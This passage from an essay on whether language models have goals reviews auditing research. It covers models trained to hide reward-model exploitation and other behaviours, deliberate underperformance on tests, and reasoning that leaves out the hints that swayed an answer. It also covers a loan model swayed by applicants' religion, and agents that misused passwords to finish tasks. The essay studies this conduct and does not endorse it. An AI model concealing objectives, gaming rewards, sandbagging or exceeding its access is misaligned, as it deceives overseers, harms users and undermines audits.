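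The replica had 52 biases to exploit. It reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it. It never reported trying to get high scores from reward models, the purpose that all 52 served. This may be because the adapter had learned to report only one peculiarity per model.

One of the 16 was a bias that the replica had started to exploit without being trained to. This is some evidence of a goal, because a system that aims at high scores would exploit the bias once it knew about it, whereas we would not expect this from a system that had only learned a separate habit for each bias in its training. A single case is weak evidence, since a habit can also spread to similar situations. A better test would be to give the model a document about a newly discovered bias, with no examples of anyone exploiting it, and see whether its answers change. Researchers could then tell the model, in another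 document, that developers had corrected the bias. If the model aims at high scores, it should stop exploiting it.

It is harder to tell whether the model conceals its objective or can't report it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. At first, the models often admitted to these behaviours when asked. Further training made them much less likely to do so, but the behaviours remained. The models could evidently describe their behaviour before this training, so they probably still had the information afterwards. But the training rewarded them for not mentioning it, and they could have learned to avoid the subject without aiming to keep people from finding out, which is what concealment in the human sense requires.

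With ten guesses, an investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. In Shenoy and colleagues' own comparison on the same 56 models, the adapter scored 59 per cent and the next-best tool scored 53 per cent.

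Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on correct descriptions, so it may have learned to detect traces that training leaves in a model's weights, much as a doctor learns to read X-rays. This differs from what MacIntyre expected years of analysis to do, which was to remove whatever keeps a person from avowing a goal. The sentence the model produces with the adapter begins with "I", but it may be closer to the wife's conclusion about her husband than to his own avowal.

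The adapter also makes mistakes we would not expect of avowals. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that researchers had trained to underperform deliberately on tests, and that ten other methods had failed to identify reliably. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers, but did the same in 15.8 per cent of answers from comparable models without this tendency. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that it consistently reported the wrong behaviour on some models. Their own adapter, which they fit to one model using that model's training data, detected all seven behaviours they had planted and made about half as many false reports. It worked even when a model had become harmful much more broadly than its training data would suggest.

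### Influences that a model leaves out

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that this reasoning often omits a hint that influenced the answer. Two studies from 2026 compare the reasoning with the answer shown to the user. Both tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a user's opinion or information about how the answers would be graded.

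*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) focuses on 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The figure ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning traces but in none of its answers.

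These numbers are rough. Researchers compared the models' reasoning with their answers by searching for keywords. *Lie to Me* reports that two ways of judging whether a model had acknowledged a hint gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. Some models may have chosen the hinted answer by mistake, uninfluenced by the hint, although this is less likely when they mentioned the hint in their reasoning.

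If a model writes about the hint in its reasoning, it is able to report the hint's influence. Leaving the hint out of its answer may still not be concealment, because developers train models to give short answers, and an answer that omits most of the reasoning will usually omit the hint too. We should therefore check whether answers that do give reasons omit the hint more often than equally important considerations. We could also ask the model directly whether the hint affected it. A false denial would be better evidence of concealment than an omission, especially if the model denied the influence only when it was not supposed to use the hint.

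*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning may be incomplete rather than misleading when it leaves out a hint. In the study, three models reasoned about the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for one model but under 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or a piece of hidden data, further attempts made little difference. The first model can evidently report the professor's influence but often doesn't. The black squares may influence the models in a way they can't describe, as the enlarged pupils in Hess's photographs influenced viewers.

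Some influences on a model's decisions never appear in its reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic search for such influences. In one example, an applicant's religion affected whether Claude Sonnet 4 approved a loan, but the model's reasoning mentioned only finances. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by a good credit record for another.

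People in the choice-blindness experiments also gave sincere reasons that had not determined their choice. The loan decisions seem most likely to reflect a tendency with no goal, since an association between religion and reliability in the training text could tip a close decision. But the model might instead aim to keep loans from people of a certain religion. To test this, we could stop it from rejecting applicants and let it only set interest rates or request documents. If it then made loans harder to get for applicants of that religion, in ways that its training text would not lead us to expect, a goal would become more plausible.

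### Models that describe their own tendencies

Conversely, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models could describe tendencies that researchers had trained into them, even though the training never included such descriptions. For example, a model trained only on examples of choosing the riskier of two gambles may describe itself as bold when asked what it is like.

This looks like an avowal, because the model doesn't have to look at a list of its choices first. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation. Either one adapter of the smallest possible kind or a single fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity was enough to produce the effect. Perhaps such a pattern makes everything connected with boldness more likely, including risky choices and the word "bold". The model would then describe itself correctly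 without having found out anything about itself.

We could test whether a model's description of itself reflects self-knowledge by asking it to describe somebody else, since Wu and colleagues' training also changed how their models judged other people. If a model that chooses risky gambles also calls a stranger bold, its description of itself is poor evidence of self-knowledge. If it calls only itself bold, and stops doing so when further training makes it cautious, the description depends on its own tendency in roughly the way self-knowledge requires.

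A correct description of a tendency may not reveal a goal. A man may know that he always orders the second-cheapest wine and have no idea what he is trying to achieve by it, if anything. Likewise, a model that calls itself bold may not be choosing gambles to achieve anything. To find out, we could offer it a safe option that pays much more and see whether it still takes the risk.

These results give only a weak reason so far to suspect that the model with the hidden objective was concealing it. If models can usually describe what training has done to them, a model that fails to do so needs some explanation, and concealment is one possibility. But the models that described themselves had learned much simpler things. With the adapter's help, the replica could describe some of its separate biases but never the objective that united them.

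### Harm, deception and responsibility

OpenAI said in October 2026 that some recent misconduct by its agents might be harmless over-persistence at their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. People can largely decide whether to keep using such an agent without one. "Something in the agent causes it to act as if it wanted to finish the task regardless of the consequences" is a neutral description, and it is enough to justify taking away the agent's access to passwords.

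The same is true of the loans. To predict how many people its model will treat unfairly, a bank needs to know how religion changes the model's decisions, and whether it still does when the forms or the instructions change. The bank doesn't need to know whether the model is hostile to those people. Even Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs are not a problem here, because they predict exactly the same conduct.

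However, the neutral description has to be broad enough to cover how the agent acts in different situations. If only a password left in plain view makes the agent act as if it wanted to finish the task, hiding the password will stop it. If it also acts this way when the obvious route is blocked, it will look for another route, and we should expect methods that nobody has seen it use. Researchers can find out which is the case by blocking routes in a safe environment, and can then predict what the agent will do without deciding whether it really has the goal.

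To deceive someone, a speaker must believe that a sentence is false, or at least not believe it is true, and say it in order to make her believe it. A misprinted timetable can give people false beliefs, but it does not deceive them in this sense. So if we say that a model deceived its users about its objective, we attribute a belief and an intention to it. A model that said "I have no hidden objective" only out of trained habit might mislead just as many people, but it would not be lying.

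Responsibility also depends on why something happened. We blame a clerk who rejects applicants out of hostility more than one who has picked up an association without noticing it, and we expect the second clerk to correct it once we point it out. Responsibility is harder to judge if a desire caused the act without being a reason for it, as in Davidson's examples. An AI system would need at least beliefs and goals that could be its reasons before we could ask whether to blame it in either way, and it may need much more.

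A model's developers and users can be responsible for the results of using it, whether or not it has goals. A bank, for example, is responsible if it knows that its model treats applicants differently according to their religion and keeps using it.
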